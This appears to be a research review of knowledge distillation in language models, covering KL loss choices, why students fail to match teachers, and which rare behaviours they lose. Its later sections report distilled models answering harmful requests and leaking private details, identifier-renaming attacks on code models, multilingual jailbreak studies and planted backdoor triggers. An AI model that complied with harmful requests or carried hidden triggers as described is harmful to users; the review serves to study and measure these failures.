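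Part of the damage comes from inflating the top probabilities and part from losing the tail, the many tokens that each have a small probability. To fix the inflation alone, Anshumann and colleagues added a "ghost token" that holds the teacher's remaining probability. With the top 50 tokens, this cut the calibration error to 0.4%, but the loss closed only 59% of the gap between training without a teacher and full distillation. So the student also needs the relative probabilities of the unlikely tokens.

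Benchmark scores can hide this. In a larger run, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as teacher and 3-billion-parameter students, the top-12 student had a higher loss than a student trained without a teacher (2.50 against 2.37) but scored a point higher on the benchmark tasks (56.6 against 55.6). The student trained on randomly sampled targets had a loss of 2.35 and scored 57.5.

Random draws help less with a rare answer to a rare input. With 50 draws per position, a token with a probability of 0.001 appears at about one position in 20, where its recorded probability is at least 0.02. These errors average out over millions of similar positions, but they may not if the distillation set has only ten.

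### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence used so far compares the models from the teacher's side. It is also called forward KL, to distinguish it from reverse KL, which swaps the two distributions:

forward KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

reverse KL = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Suppose the teacher gives a common answer 99% of the time and a rare one 1% of the time. The two losses penalise students quite differently for getting the rare answer wrong.

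| Student's probability for the rare answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.144 |
| 0.01, the same as the teacher's | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| 0.000001 | 0.082 | 0.010 |

Forward KL grows without limit as the student's probability for the rare answer approaches zero. Reverse KL never rises above about 0.010, even if the student drops the answer completely, but it penalises overuse about twice as heavily as forward KL. In the last row, forward KL's gradient pushes the rare answer's logit up about 1,000 times as hard as reverse KL's. Reverse KL therefore does almost nothing to bring back a rare answer that the student has stopped giving.

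The choice between forward and reverse KL matters only when the student can't match the teacher or is still far from doing so. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* shows that the two losses have nearly the same gradient close to a perfect match. If a student finishes training with forward KL without matching its teacher, its predictions are on average more spread out than the teacher's, with entropy higher by exactly the remaining KL divergence. Reverse KL usually makes the student's predictions narrower.

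Experiments have given conflicting results on whether forward or reverse KL works better. With forward KL, Anshumann and colleagues' student reached a loss of 2.75 on text, against 3.37 with reverse KL. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports 2.42 against 2.70 for a student of 546 million parameters. However, *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that recent work on language models often reports better results with reverse KL. These findings may be compatible, because they come from different tests. The loss on ordinary text heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to the actual next token, so it favours forward KL. A test that scores only the answers a student writes penalises the student less for dropping unusual ones.

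A trainer who has only the teacher's text can't use reverse KL, which needs the teacher's probabilities. Training on sampled text is a form of forward KL and has the right target on average, but the text provides only one sampled token per position. If the teacher gives some answer once in 1,000 times, that answer has a 90% chance of being absent from 100 sampled replies and a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000. When it is absent, nothing in the training text distinguishes it from an answer the teacher would never give.

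### When the student writes the training text

On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own attempts, has an advantage in some rare situations. A capable teacher seldom makes the student's mistakes, so its own text contains few examples of how to recover from them. The student's attempts include many of these mistakes, so the teacher can score what the student does after making them.

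The student also determines which situations the teacher scores, as *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes explicit. If the student never writes a clarifying question, the teacher never scores the text that should follow one. In the most common version of on-policy distillation, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the teacher scores only the token that the student chose. A student that gives the opening of a rare reply a probability of one in a million would therefore have to write about a million replies for the teacher to score that opening once.

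Trainers usually combine the student's own text with reverse KL, so it is hard to tell which one narrows the student's outputs. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* separates the two by distilling Qwen3 teachers into a student of 0.6 billion parameters, using every combination of text source and KL direction. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, regardless of who wrote the text. Using the student's own text raised entropy by a third to a half as much as the choice of KL changed it. Each result comes from a single run, but together they suggest that a trainer could keep using the student's own text and switch to a loss that suppresses rare answers less.

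Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, examined a popular form of truncation that keeps the teacher's top k tokens and rescales both models' probabilities on them to sum to one. In the four-token example, take k = 2 and a student with probabilities (0.20, 0.10, 0.35, 0.35). Rescaling its first two gives (0.67, 0.33), the same as the teacher's, so the loss is zero even though the student puts 70% of its probability on tokens to which the teacher gives 10%. This loss gives the tail's logits no gradient, so it doesn't push the tail towards zero as Anshumann and colleagues' top-K loss does.

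In practice, the student's tail grew during training. Huang and Wei distilled OpenThinker3-7B into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with k = 16, then repeated the run with one extra token that stands for the whole tail. The extra token raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 33.4 to 38.7. It raised the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions outside the training topic, much more, from 23.1 to 76.3. Without the extra token, the damage was much smaller for a 1.7-billion-parameter student from the Qwen3 family. Huang and Wei found that the tail grows mainly when the teacher is far more capable than the student and k is 64 or less.

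Their correction matches only the total probability of the tail. The difference between their loss and the full reverse KL is

student's tail probability × KL divergence between the two models' tails

This term is small when the tail is small. A student can therefore give rare answers the right total probability and still favour the wrong ones, with almost no increase in its loss.

### Missing data, capacity or optimisation?

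A student can fail to reproduce a behaviour because the distillation set doesn't show it, because the student is too small, or because the optimiser doesn't find weights that would reproduce it. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues tried to separate these causes, mostly with small image classifiers. They measured agreement, the share of images on which student and teacher choose the same class.

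Stanton and colleagues first tried an easy case, distilling LeNet-5, a very small network for recognising digits, into a student with the same architecture. With enough images, teacher and student agreed on more than 99% of the test set. The researchers then moved to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and a 56-layer network called ResNet-56. The student again had the same architecture as the teacher, so it had the capacity to match it. But agreement stayed below 80%, even after they added up to 50,000 synthetic images to the distillation set.

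More or better data helped only a little. When the teacher was an average of five ResNet-56 networks, the student agreed with it on 84.5% of test images after training with ordinary cropping and flipping, and on 86% with the best method of altering the training images. Giving the student images that the teacher had not trained on brought agreement to about 85%.

The student often failed to match its teacher even on the images it was trained on. When Stanton and colleagues rotated, flipped and recoloured these images, agreement fell to 60%, although the student was the same size as the teacher. In a simpler experiment with a 20-layer network, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000.

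They then tested whether the starting point was to blame by mixing the trained teacher's weights with random ones:

starting weights = λ × teacher's weights + (1 − λ) × random weights

With λ at 0.25 or below, the student got stuck at a poor solution. At 0.375 and above, its agreement with the teacher on the training images came close to 100%. This is strong evidence that the optimiser was the obstacle in this experiment, because matching weights existed but training reached them only when it started nearby.

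Starting Stanton and colleagues' students from the teacher's initial random weights made no difference. Those students agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students that started from unrelated weights. A shared start was decisive in the subliminal learning experiment with digits, but there the student saw only outputs that had nothing to do with digits. Stanton and colleagues' students saw the probabilities for every class, so they could learn the task from any start.

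Later studies support the basic finding. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that students never fully agreed with their teachers, though on small datasets the students that agreed more gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that language models agreed with their teachers more after distillation than after ordinary fine-tuning, but that agreement was only weakly related to the student's performance. A student's high score is therefore weak evidence that it behaves like its teacher.

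Capacity does matter when the student is small enough. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies classifiers for particle physics. Distillation reduced the distance between student and teacher in all 30 main pairings, by more than half on average. But a transformer with only 1,000 parameters was as far from its teacher with distillation as without it.

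The causes are harder to separate in current language models. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained students of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, using seven pairings of student and teacher. Two of the teachers were copies of the student trained further with reinforcement learning, and the other five were larger models.

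| | Teacher trained from the student | Larger teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in loss after 200 updates | 96.2% | 25.1% |
| Share of the accuracy gap closed | 71–77% | 13–48% |

With the larger teachers, the loss stopped falling early, while much of the disagreement between student and teacher remained. Limiting the loss to part of the vocabulary is unlikely to be the reason, since one student behaved much the same when the loss covered all of it. Training on the teacher's answers first didn't help. Zhao and colleagues saw the gradients weaken early but could not establish why. A teacher trained from the student's own weights is the same size as the student and close to it in weights, so comparing it with the larger teachers can't separate the effect of capacity from that of optimisation. A teacher of the student's size with its own pretraining could help to separate them.

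Missing data, low capacity and poor optimisation need different remedies. Extra examples can help if the distillation set lacked the behaviour, but they can't make up for a student that is too small, and they may make optimisation harder. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments, adding images raised the student's agreement with the teacher on the test set but lowered it on the training set.

### Giving rare cases more weight

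The simplest remedy is to add more examples of the rare behaviour. Increasing the behaviour in the opening calculation from one token in 100,000 to one in 1,000 raises its share of the loss from 0.05% to about 5%. Multiplying the loss on the existing examples by 100 has a similar effect on the average gradient, but it adds no variety, and a student may memorise those few examples. The added inputs also have to be relevant. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments, students trained with extra images that were noise or came from an unrelated source did worse than students trained with ordinary cropping and flipping.

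There is good evidence for reweighting in image classification. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Balanced Knowledge Distillation for Long-tailed Learning*, used datasets in which some classes have over 1,000 training images and others as few as five. Their loss adds a reweighted distillation term to the ordinary loss on the correct labels:

loss on labels + T² Σ ωᵢ pᵢ log(ωᵢ pᵢ / qᵢ)

The weight ωᵢ is larger for rarer classes, and they rescale the products ωᵢpᵢ to sum to one. Under their formula, a class with five images gets about 240 times the weight of one with 1,280. These are the accuracies with ordinary and with reweighted distillation:

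| Dataset | Classes with over 100 images | Classes with under 20 images | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT (objects) | 58.8 → 54.6 | 3.4 → 20.4 | 35.8 → 41.6 |
| Places-LT (scenes) | 45.7 → 41.9 | 9.0 → 30.0 | 30.7 → 38.4 |
| iNaturalist 2018 (species) | 72.6 → 67.1 | 57.4 → 67.6 | 62.2 → 66.8 |

Rare classes gained 10 to 21 points, and common ones lost about 4 to 5. The overall average rose because the test sets contain as many images of rare classes as of common ones. If rare classes had been as rare in the test sets as in training, the same student's average would probably have fallen. The result also depends on which loss is reweighted, since reweighting the loss on the labels, with no teacher, lowered overall accuracy on all three datasets.

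The teacher and student were the same size, and the teacher was poor at rare classes (3.6% accuracy on those in ImageNet-LT). The reweighted students did much better than their teacher, so the experiment shows that reweighting can correct a bias towards common classes. It is weaker evidence that reweighting would help a small student keep a rare skill that a large teacher has.

Language models have no class counts to set the weights, so a trainer needs another sign that a token matters. Anshumann and colleagues used twice the learning rate on hard tokens as on easy ones and mixed in a small loss on the actual text. Their 3-billion-parameter student's loss fell from 2.35 to 2.32, but its calibration error rose from 0.2% to 1.7%, and after instruction tuning it scored slightly lower than the student without this change. They suspect that the extra weight inflated the tail and left the student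 underconfident.

*DiffGate* (2026) found that disagreement between teacher and student is an unreliable guide to the student's mistakes. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, average disagreement was almost the same on correct and incorrect mathematical solutions, and the largest disagreements were often about ordinary words. DiffGate instead checks each solution automatically and applies the teacher's scores only to those that fail. Mathematics and programming usually have automatic checkers, but for a behaviour such as asking a user what they meant, someone would first have to decide that it matters and write a test for it.

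## Which rare but important behaviours have students been found to lose?

You can't tell from a student's average score whether it has kept a rare behaviour, so researchers have to test for that behaviour directly. They have tested the robustness of code models and whether students still refuse harmful requests, admit ignorance and recite training text. All the results below come from language models.

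A gap between teacher and student may not be caused by distillation, because the student is usually smaller and has often trained on different data. The best control is a second model of the student's size, trained on the same data as the student but without a teacher. Among these studies, only the two on memorisation make that comparison.

### Code models and renamed variables

CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are models that classify source code, each with about 125 million parameters. *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2025) compares them with students that other researchers had distilled from them. One of the three distillation methods shrinks CodeBERT from 476 megabytes to 3. The models decide whether two pieces of code are equivalent in the clone detection task, and whether a function from a C library contains a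 vulnerability in the security task. Half of each task's training examples went to fine-tuning the teacher and the other half to distillation.

| Task and teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Compressor student | AVATAR student | MORPH student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 96.7 | 95.5 | 93.1 | 95.7 |
| Clone detection, GraphCodeBERT | 96.5 | 93.9 | 93.6 | 96.3 |
| Security, CodeBERT | 61.7 | 59.2 | 60.6 | 59.4 |
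| Security, GraphCodeBERT | 60.8 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 59.7 |

No student was more than 3.6 points behind its teacher. Awal and colleagues then attacked the models by renaming identifiers such as variables, which doesn't change what the code does. For each program a model had classified correctly, the attack searched for new names that would change the model's answer.

The paper's summary reports "up to 285% greater performance drop" for students under attack but doesn't show the calculation. The nearest result is for CodeBERT on clone detection, where one attack did about three times as much damage to the AVATAR student as to the teacher. That is about 200% more, so "285% greater" probably means that the student's drop was 2.85 times the teacher's. Either way, the figure is a percentage of the teacher's drop, not the number of points by which accuracy fell. It is also the most extreme case. The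 gaps were much smaller for GraphCodeBERT and for the security task, and on clone detection some attacks succeeded more often against the teacher than against the student.

The paper's other headline figure, 62% behavioural discrepancies, comes from MetaCompress, a set of tests that leave the inputs unchanged. One test uses only the inputs on which the teacher gives its answer a probability of at least 90%. The student fails if it chooses the other answer or gives the same answer a probability below 90%. GraphCodeBERT's AVATAR student failed on 62% of these inputs on the security task, but failure rates on clone detection were only 3–4%.

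This test is strict, since a student fails it by giving the same answer with a probability of 0.89 instead of 0.91. It also treats the teacher's confidence as correct, but the teacher, GraphCodeBERT, was right on only 60.8% of the security examples, so a less confident student may sometimes have been better calibrated.

A simpler MetaCompress test measures how often the teacher and student choose different answers. On the security task, they disagreed on 29–36% of functions. GraphCodeBERT's AVATAR student disagreed with its teacher on 36%, although its accuracy was only 1.5 points lower. The task has two possible answers, so exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. The teacher must therefore have been right and the student wrong on about 19% of functions, and the reverse on about 17%.

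It is hard to say how much of this fragility came from distillation, because the comparison has no equally small model trained only on the correct labels. Shrinking a model from 476 megabytes to 3 might make it fragile however it is trained.

Missing data is part of the problem, because adding renamed code to the distillation set can help. MORPH trains the student on the teacher's answers to altered but equivalent code. *Metamorphic Based Many Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code related Tasks*, which introduced the method, reports that its students were 47% more robust than AVATAR's, with equal or higher accuracy. However, Awal and colleagues found that MORPH's GraphCodeBERT student was less robust than AVATAR's on the security task under all three attacks. MORPH's developers measured how often answers changed between a program and its altered versions, while the attacks search for the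 names most likely to fool a particular model, so a student can improve on typical renamings and still fail on names found by a search.

### Refusing harmful requests

Distilled reasoning models are often worse than ordinary chat models at refusing harmful requests. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with instruction-tuned models of matching size. Reasoning training raised average accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, from 49.8% to 70.8%. But on a set of adversarial prompts, the safety score fell from 80% for the instruction-tuned models to 20% for the distilled ones. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) also found that simple distillation for reasoning systematically weakened safety, whether or not the student reasoned at length before answering.

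Part of this gap may not be a loss, because the students may not have started from the instruction-tuned models they are compared with. A student that started from a version with no safety training did not have the habit of refusing before distillation.

A student that answers harmful requests may be copying a teacher that doesn't refuse them either. Many of these students learned from text written by DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested R1 on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and found that it gave harmful answers to 58.8% of those about misinformation. On requests about chemical and biological weapons, R1 was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on.

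Selecting R1's safe answers doesn't fully solve this. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained students on safe responses from R1 and found that the students still produced harmful ones. The students trained on R1's reasoning as well as its final answers, and the researchers found several risky patterns in that reasoning even though the answers were safe. The reasoning sometimes didn't identify the request as harmful, went back and forth on whether to fulfil it, or included harmful details.

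A student has lost the ability to refuse harmful requests only if it refused them before training and stopped afterwards. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, found this loss in two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. They fine-tuned both on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning from a distilled dataset with no harmful content.

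| | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to 300 harmful requests | 10.0% | 20.3% | 13.3% | 25.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions about safety | 69.1% | 57.9% | 79.5% | 76.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 29.7% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 35.7% |

Harmful answers roughly doubled, while science scores barely changed. Each model stayed the same size, so capacity can't explain the difference. The later training evidently overwrote some of the earlier safety training.

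The effect does not always appear. Zhu and colleagues looked for cases where safety fell while reasoning held steady or improved. They did not find this in two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They also did not find it in Gemma 3 4B, where the safety changes were mixed, or in Ministral 3 3B, which became much worse at reasoning but no more harmful.

It is also unclear whether the teacher's text caused the drop in safety. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on data that was not overtly harmful also weakened safety. Isolating the teacher's influence would require fine-tuning a second copy of each model on the same problems, with solutions written by people.

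A linear classifier using the fine-tuned Qwen models' activations could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy. A second classifier, which tried to predict whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise harmful requests but no longer act on that recognition. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because most of the models' answers to harmful requests were still not harmful.

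The decision whether to refuse may instead have moved into the written reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, for some prompts, whether DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student refuses can depend on the first sentence of its reasoning. A Qwen student of the same teacher showed the same pattern, but in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the decision developed more gradually.

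### Can a student keep or regain its refusals?

Zhu and colleagues could prevent most of the damage by adding a penalty to the fine-tuning loss. At each chosen layer, they found the direction s that best separates refusals from compliant answers in the original model. They then penalised

((h_new − h_original) · s)²

where h_new and h_original are the activations of the model in training and of its original version. This restored safety in both Qwen models and preserved their reasoning scores. It is a narrow kind of feature distillation in which the original model is the teacher and the student has to match it along only one direction per layer. The first choice of layers was sometimes too small, because the activations then shifted in layers that the penalty didn't cover. Zhu and colleagues dealt with this by measuring the shift after training and adding layers where necessary.

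A model can also relearn to refuse by training on its own answers. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trained reasoning models on safety data that the models had generated themselves. For Qwen3-8B, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 19.6% to 4.5%, and reasoning scores stayed close to their earlier level or rose. The rate fell less for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, from 50.2% to 42.2%, and its reasoning score rose by about 3.5 points. A model that can write useful safety data for itself must still have some ability to refuse, even if it often fails to use it.

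In the same experiments, learning safety from a larger teacher weakened the student's reasoning. SafeChain, which trains the student on R1's reasoning and answers to safety prompts, lowered the reasoning score of DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student from 67.7% to 64.1%. When the student trained on data it had generated itself, the score was 67.6%. Training on its own text probably changes the student less, because that text is closer to what it already produces.

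Even a teacher that refuses reliably can leave its students less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to teach students to resist harmful prompts in several languages. The prompts succeeded against o1-mini only 3.1% of the time, but the students became less safe after training, and their scores on school mathematics also fell. This happened even though the distillation set was full of refusals. The paper suggests that the students copied the form of the refusals without learning what makes a prompt harmful, and that small flaws in the teacher's answers became larger ones in the students.

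Larger students don't always respond more safely. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested R1's students on risky questions in Chinese. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave the least harmless responses, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student was generally better at refusing than the 70-billion-parameter Llama student. These two students differ in family as well as size, so comparing them can't separate the effects of each.

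Neither of these studies measures whether a student loses the ability to use a language, since a student might write a language fluently and still fail to refuse requests in it. If the frequency argument is right, students should lose more ability in languages with little text in the distillation set than in English. Testing this would require scoring each language separately and comparing the student with a small model trained without a teacher, because small models may be weak in such languages anyway.

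### Admitting ignorance

A model should decline a question when it has no way to know the answer. Kini and colleagues tested whether models do this by asking about events between August and December 2025, after the training data of every model in the study ended. They also tested several other behaviours. In the table, "distilled" and "trained on reasoning traces" are the study's categories, although training on traces is also distillation if another model wrote them.

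| | Instruction-tuned | Distilled | Trained on reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined questions about later events | 24.5% | 8.2% | 77.4% |
| Declined short moral questions | 0.5% | 32.0% | 82.7% |
| Answered those moral questions correctly | 59.1% | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| Gave stereotyped responses to a neutral prompt | 4.9% | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Leaked private details after three examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% | 82.7% |

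The distilled models were worse than the instruction-tuned ones at choosing which questions to decline. They declined questions about later events only a third as often. Declining these questions matters because even the instruction-tuned models answered only 5.2% of them correctly. The distilled models also declined moral questions, which they should have answered, far more often.

The models trained on reasoning traces, by contrast, declined most questions about later events, but they also declined most questions about 2023, which they should have been able to answer. A high refusal rate on unanswerable questions is therefore good only if the model still answers the ones it can.

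The distilled models leaked less private information than the instruction-tuned ones. Kini and colleagues put personal details such as email addresses in the prompt and then asked for them. When the prompt included three examples of refusing, the distilled models leaked details in 5.1% of cases, compared with 22.4% for the instruction-tuned models. When the examples encouraged disclosure instead, the rates were 49.7% and 96.5%. With no examples, the difference was small, at 81.5% and 86.3%.

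As with refusal, these comparisons are with another model of the same size, which may not have been the student's starting point. They show what a user would gain or lose by switching models. To attribute the difference to distillation, researchers would have to test the student before training, or train a copy of it on the same questions without the teacher's answers.

For MetaCompress's test of "calibration alignment", Awal and colleagues sort inputs into groups by the teacher's confidence and compare the teacher's and student's accuracy in each group. On the security task, the average difference reached 14 percentage points for CodeBERT's students. The test doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense, because its formula never uses the student's confidence. A student could score perfectly and still be badly overconfident.

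### Memorised passages

Language models can recite some of their training text word for word. This is a problem if the text is private, so it is often welcome when a student loses this ability. It is also the loss for which researchers have the clearest evidence that distillation itself is the cause.

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia 12B on a million passages of web text, then used it to teach Pythia 1.4B on the same passages, with KL divergence at a temperature of 2. For comparison, they fine-tuned another Pythia 1.4B on the same passages without a teacher. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. They repeated the experiment with smaller teachers from two other model families.

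| Share of passages memorised | Pythia | OLMo-2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33% | 8.90% | 3.45% |
| Small model without a teacher | 0.17% | 0.40% | 0.86% |
| Student | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.26% |

The students memorised less than half as much as the small models trained without a teacher, yet they predicted new text slightly or considerably better. For Pythia, the student's loss on new text was 2.85, compared with 2.87 for the model trained without a teacher. Singh (2025) also found in *From Teacher to Student* that distillation reduced memorisation compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

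The Pythia teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the small model trained without a teacher had not, and the student memorised only 18 of them. Those passages may have been too hard for a model of 1.4 billion parameters. The student also failed to memorise 696 passages that both the teacher and the other small model had memorised. Neither size nor missing data can explain this, because the other small model was the same size and trained on the same passages.

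Borkar and colleagues think that the teacher's probabilities let the student stay uncertain about passages it finds hard, whereas ordinary training pushes it to assign all the probability to the actual next token. However, the teacher is very confident on passages it has memorised, so its probabilities there should be almost the same as the ordinary training target. Temperature may matter more. If there are only two possible tokens, a temperature of 2 lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.91, and raising the temperature reduced memorisation.

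Another of their experiments suggests that softened targets are not the whole explanation. They trained a student on text the teacher had generated, without using the teacher's probabilities, and it also memorised 0.07% of the passages. The teacher and the small model trained without a teacher had both memorised 1,372 passages. For these, the teacher's 50-token continuation was by definition identical to the original, so the student and the other small model trained on the same words. They also used the same kind of loss, but the student memorised only 673 of these passages.

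Training on the teacher's text carried a somewhat higher privacy risk than training on its probabilities. The student trained on text memorised 50 of the passages that only the teacher had memorised, compared with 18 for the student trained on probabilities. A student that recites less is not necessarily private. Wang cites earlier research in which distillation alone gave limited protection against membership inference, which tests whether a particular example was in the training data.

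The same result is a drawback if someone wants the student to remember an unusual fact or quote a law exactly. The passages that students did memorise were mostly text that compresses well, meaning repetitive or predictable text. Little-known facts are hard to predict, so a distilled student might lose them more readily than an ordinary small model would. This is only an inference from memorised passages, and a student might know a fact that appears in many wordings without being able to recite any of them.

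### Planted triggers

A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a phrase that makes a model produce a response someone secretly trained into it. Planted triggers are useful for testing distillation because the person who planted one knows exactly how the teacher should respond. The response can also be simple enough for any student to learn, so if a student loses it, the student's size is probably not the reason.

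A memorised passage works similarly, since a specific opening produces a specific continuation. Borkar and colleagues' data therefore give a rough idea of how often such behaviour survives. The Pythia student had memorised 706 passages, 694 of which its teacher had also memorised. The researchers removed all 706 from the distillation set and trained a new student with the same teacher. The new student memorised four passages, none of which were among those removed.

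The gradient argument implies that planted triggers should usually disappear in the same way if the distillation set contains neither the trigger nor the planted response and the student does not inherit weights from the teacher. But a memorised passage is an imperfect substitute for a planted behaviour, which may be broader than one fixed continuation.

### What probably caused each loss

| Behaviour | Likely cause | Main evidence |
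|---|---|---|
| Reciting passages removed from the distillation set | Absent from the data | The earlier student memorised them when they were in the set |
| Giving the same answer after variables are renamed | Too little capacity, missing data or both | The students are tiny, but training on altered code can help |
| Choosing the right name in DistilGPT-2 | Too little capacity, or the choice of copied layers | The student has only six of its teacher's 12 layers |
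| Refusing harmful requests, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | Overwritten by later training | The same models were safer before training |
| Refusing harmful requests, R1's students | Overwritten, copied from the teacher or never present | R1 also answers many harmful requests |
| Declining questions about later events | Overwritten or never present | The comparison model may not be the starting point |

Capacity is the hardest of these causes to establish. Smaller students are often worse, but they may also differ from larger ones in their starting model or training run. A convincing test would distil students of several sizes from one model family on the same data, and also train a model of each size without a teacher. If only the smallest students lost the behaviour, and models of the same size trained without a teacher also lacked it, capacity would be the likely cause.

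Overwriting is easier to test, because researchers can measure whether the student had the behaviour before training. They have also shown the most direct remedies for overwriting, since the behaviour was in the weights at the start. Zhu and colleagues' penalty protects the behaviour during training, and self-generated data can strengthen it afterwards.

The 696 passages that only the Pythia student failed to memorise don't fit any of these causes. They were in the distillation set, a model of the same size could memorise them, and the student had not learned and then forgotten them. Something about learning from a teacher made the student less likely to memorise them. Nobody has shown whether it also makes students less likely to learn rare behaviour that a developer would want to keep.

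## How can one test whether a student kept what matters?

Developers usually report a student's score on one main benchmark next to its teacher's. Wang argues that close scores don't show that the student has kept the teacher's abilities, and calls the belief that they do the "retention assumption." The fine-tuned Qwen models that kept their science scores while giving twice as many harmful answers are a counterexample to this assumption.

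Wang describes distillation as a lossy projection. Suppose we list everything we could observe about a model M on an input x:

Φ(M, x) = (answer, confidence, whether it refuses, sources it cites, …)

Training and testing cover only some entries of this list. If P keeps those entries and drops the others, a successful distillation makes P Φ(S, x) close to P Φ(T, x) on the distillation set. The full lists can still differ greatly in the entries that P drops.

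This argument shows that a student can lose something nobody observed, not that it will. The entries are related, and a student that matches the teacher's full probabilities will pick up much of its confidence too. So someone has to measure each possible loss, which Wang defines as

loss of ability c = average over x in the stress set for c of d(φ(T, x), φ(S, x))

The stress set contains inputs on which the ability matters, φ is an observable proxy for the ability, and d measures the mismatch between teacher and student. For refusals, φ could be 1 when a model refuses and 0 when it answers. Suppose the teacher refuses 270 of 300 harmful requests, and the student refuses 240 of those 270 and none of the others. The two models disagree on 30 requests, so the loss is 30/300 = 0.1.

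The formula counts any difference from the teacher as a loss, so a student that refuses all 300 requests also scores 0.1, even though it is safer. A useful report therefore has to give the direction of the difference as well as its size.

### A Distillation Loss Statement

Wang proposes that papers on distillation include a short Distillation Loss Statement with eight items. Here is one for an invented student that answers customers' questions for a chain of pharmacies:

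| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Answers questions about medicines in English, with a pharmacist on call |
| Primary metric | Accuracy on 5,000 ordinary questions: teacher 91%, student 90% |
| Critical abilities beyond that metric | Recognising a possible overdose; admitting that the leaflet doesn't contain the answer |
| Preservation targets | The teacher's full probabilities on 20,000 extra questions of these two kinds |
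| Stress sets | 3,000 messages describing an overdose; 1,000 questions with the relevant leaflet passage removed |
| Observed or unmeasured losses | Overdoses missed: teacher 3, student 24. Answers invented without the passage: teacher 4%, student 11%. Other languages not tested |
| Accepted losses or intended differences | The student gives shorter explanations, and refuses fewer harmless questions than the teacher |
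| Deployment implication | A separate filter must send possible overdoses to the pharmacist; the student must not answer without a leaflet passage |

Someone who saw only the two accuracy figures would not know that this student misses eight times as many overdoses as its teacher.

Some objections Wang considers are easy to answer. A small model can't be expected to keep everything, but a developer can still name the losses that matter. Wang agrees that for a narrow, low-risk task, the main score may be enough and a very short statement will do. A developer who can't see the teacher's probabilities can still sample the teacher repeatedly to learn how its answers vary and when it refuses. A student may also differ from its teacher because it corrects a fault, so the statement has a place for intended differences.

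The objection about cost and consistency is harder to answer. Wang standardises the questions but sets no threshold for an acceptable loss, because a calibration error that is harmless in a toy classifier may be unacceptable in a medical assistant. Developers could therefore choose an easy stress set or call a serious loss acceptable. Wang also concedes that many abilities are hard to define and measure, especially from outputs alone. MetaCompress does such testing for code models, but Wang's paper doesn't test whether publishing these statements would change which students people build or use.

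### Why average scores miss rare losses

Suppose a behaviour matters on one prompt in 10,000. The probability that a random test set of 10,000 prompts contains no such prompt is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

A set of 30,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing at least one prompt where the behaviour matters, but the loss would still be too small to detect from the overall score. If the student failed every time the behaviour mattered, its expected accuracy would fall by 0.01 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves the score of a model with a true accuracy of 90% by about 0.3 points on 10,000 random prompts, which is about 30 times as much.

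A stress set avoids this problem because every prompt in it is relevant. Suppose the student gets all n prompts right. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So if the student has no failures on 3,000 relevant prompts, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Finding 3,000 relevant prompts by random sampling would take about 30 million prompts.

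Whether a 0.1% failure rate is low enough depends on the use. If the behaviour matters on one prompt in 10,000, a service that answers 10 million prompts a day would have about one failure a day.

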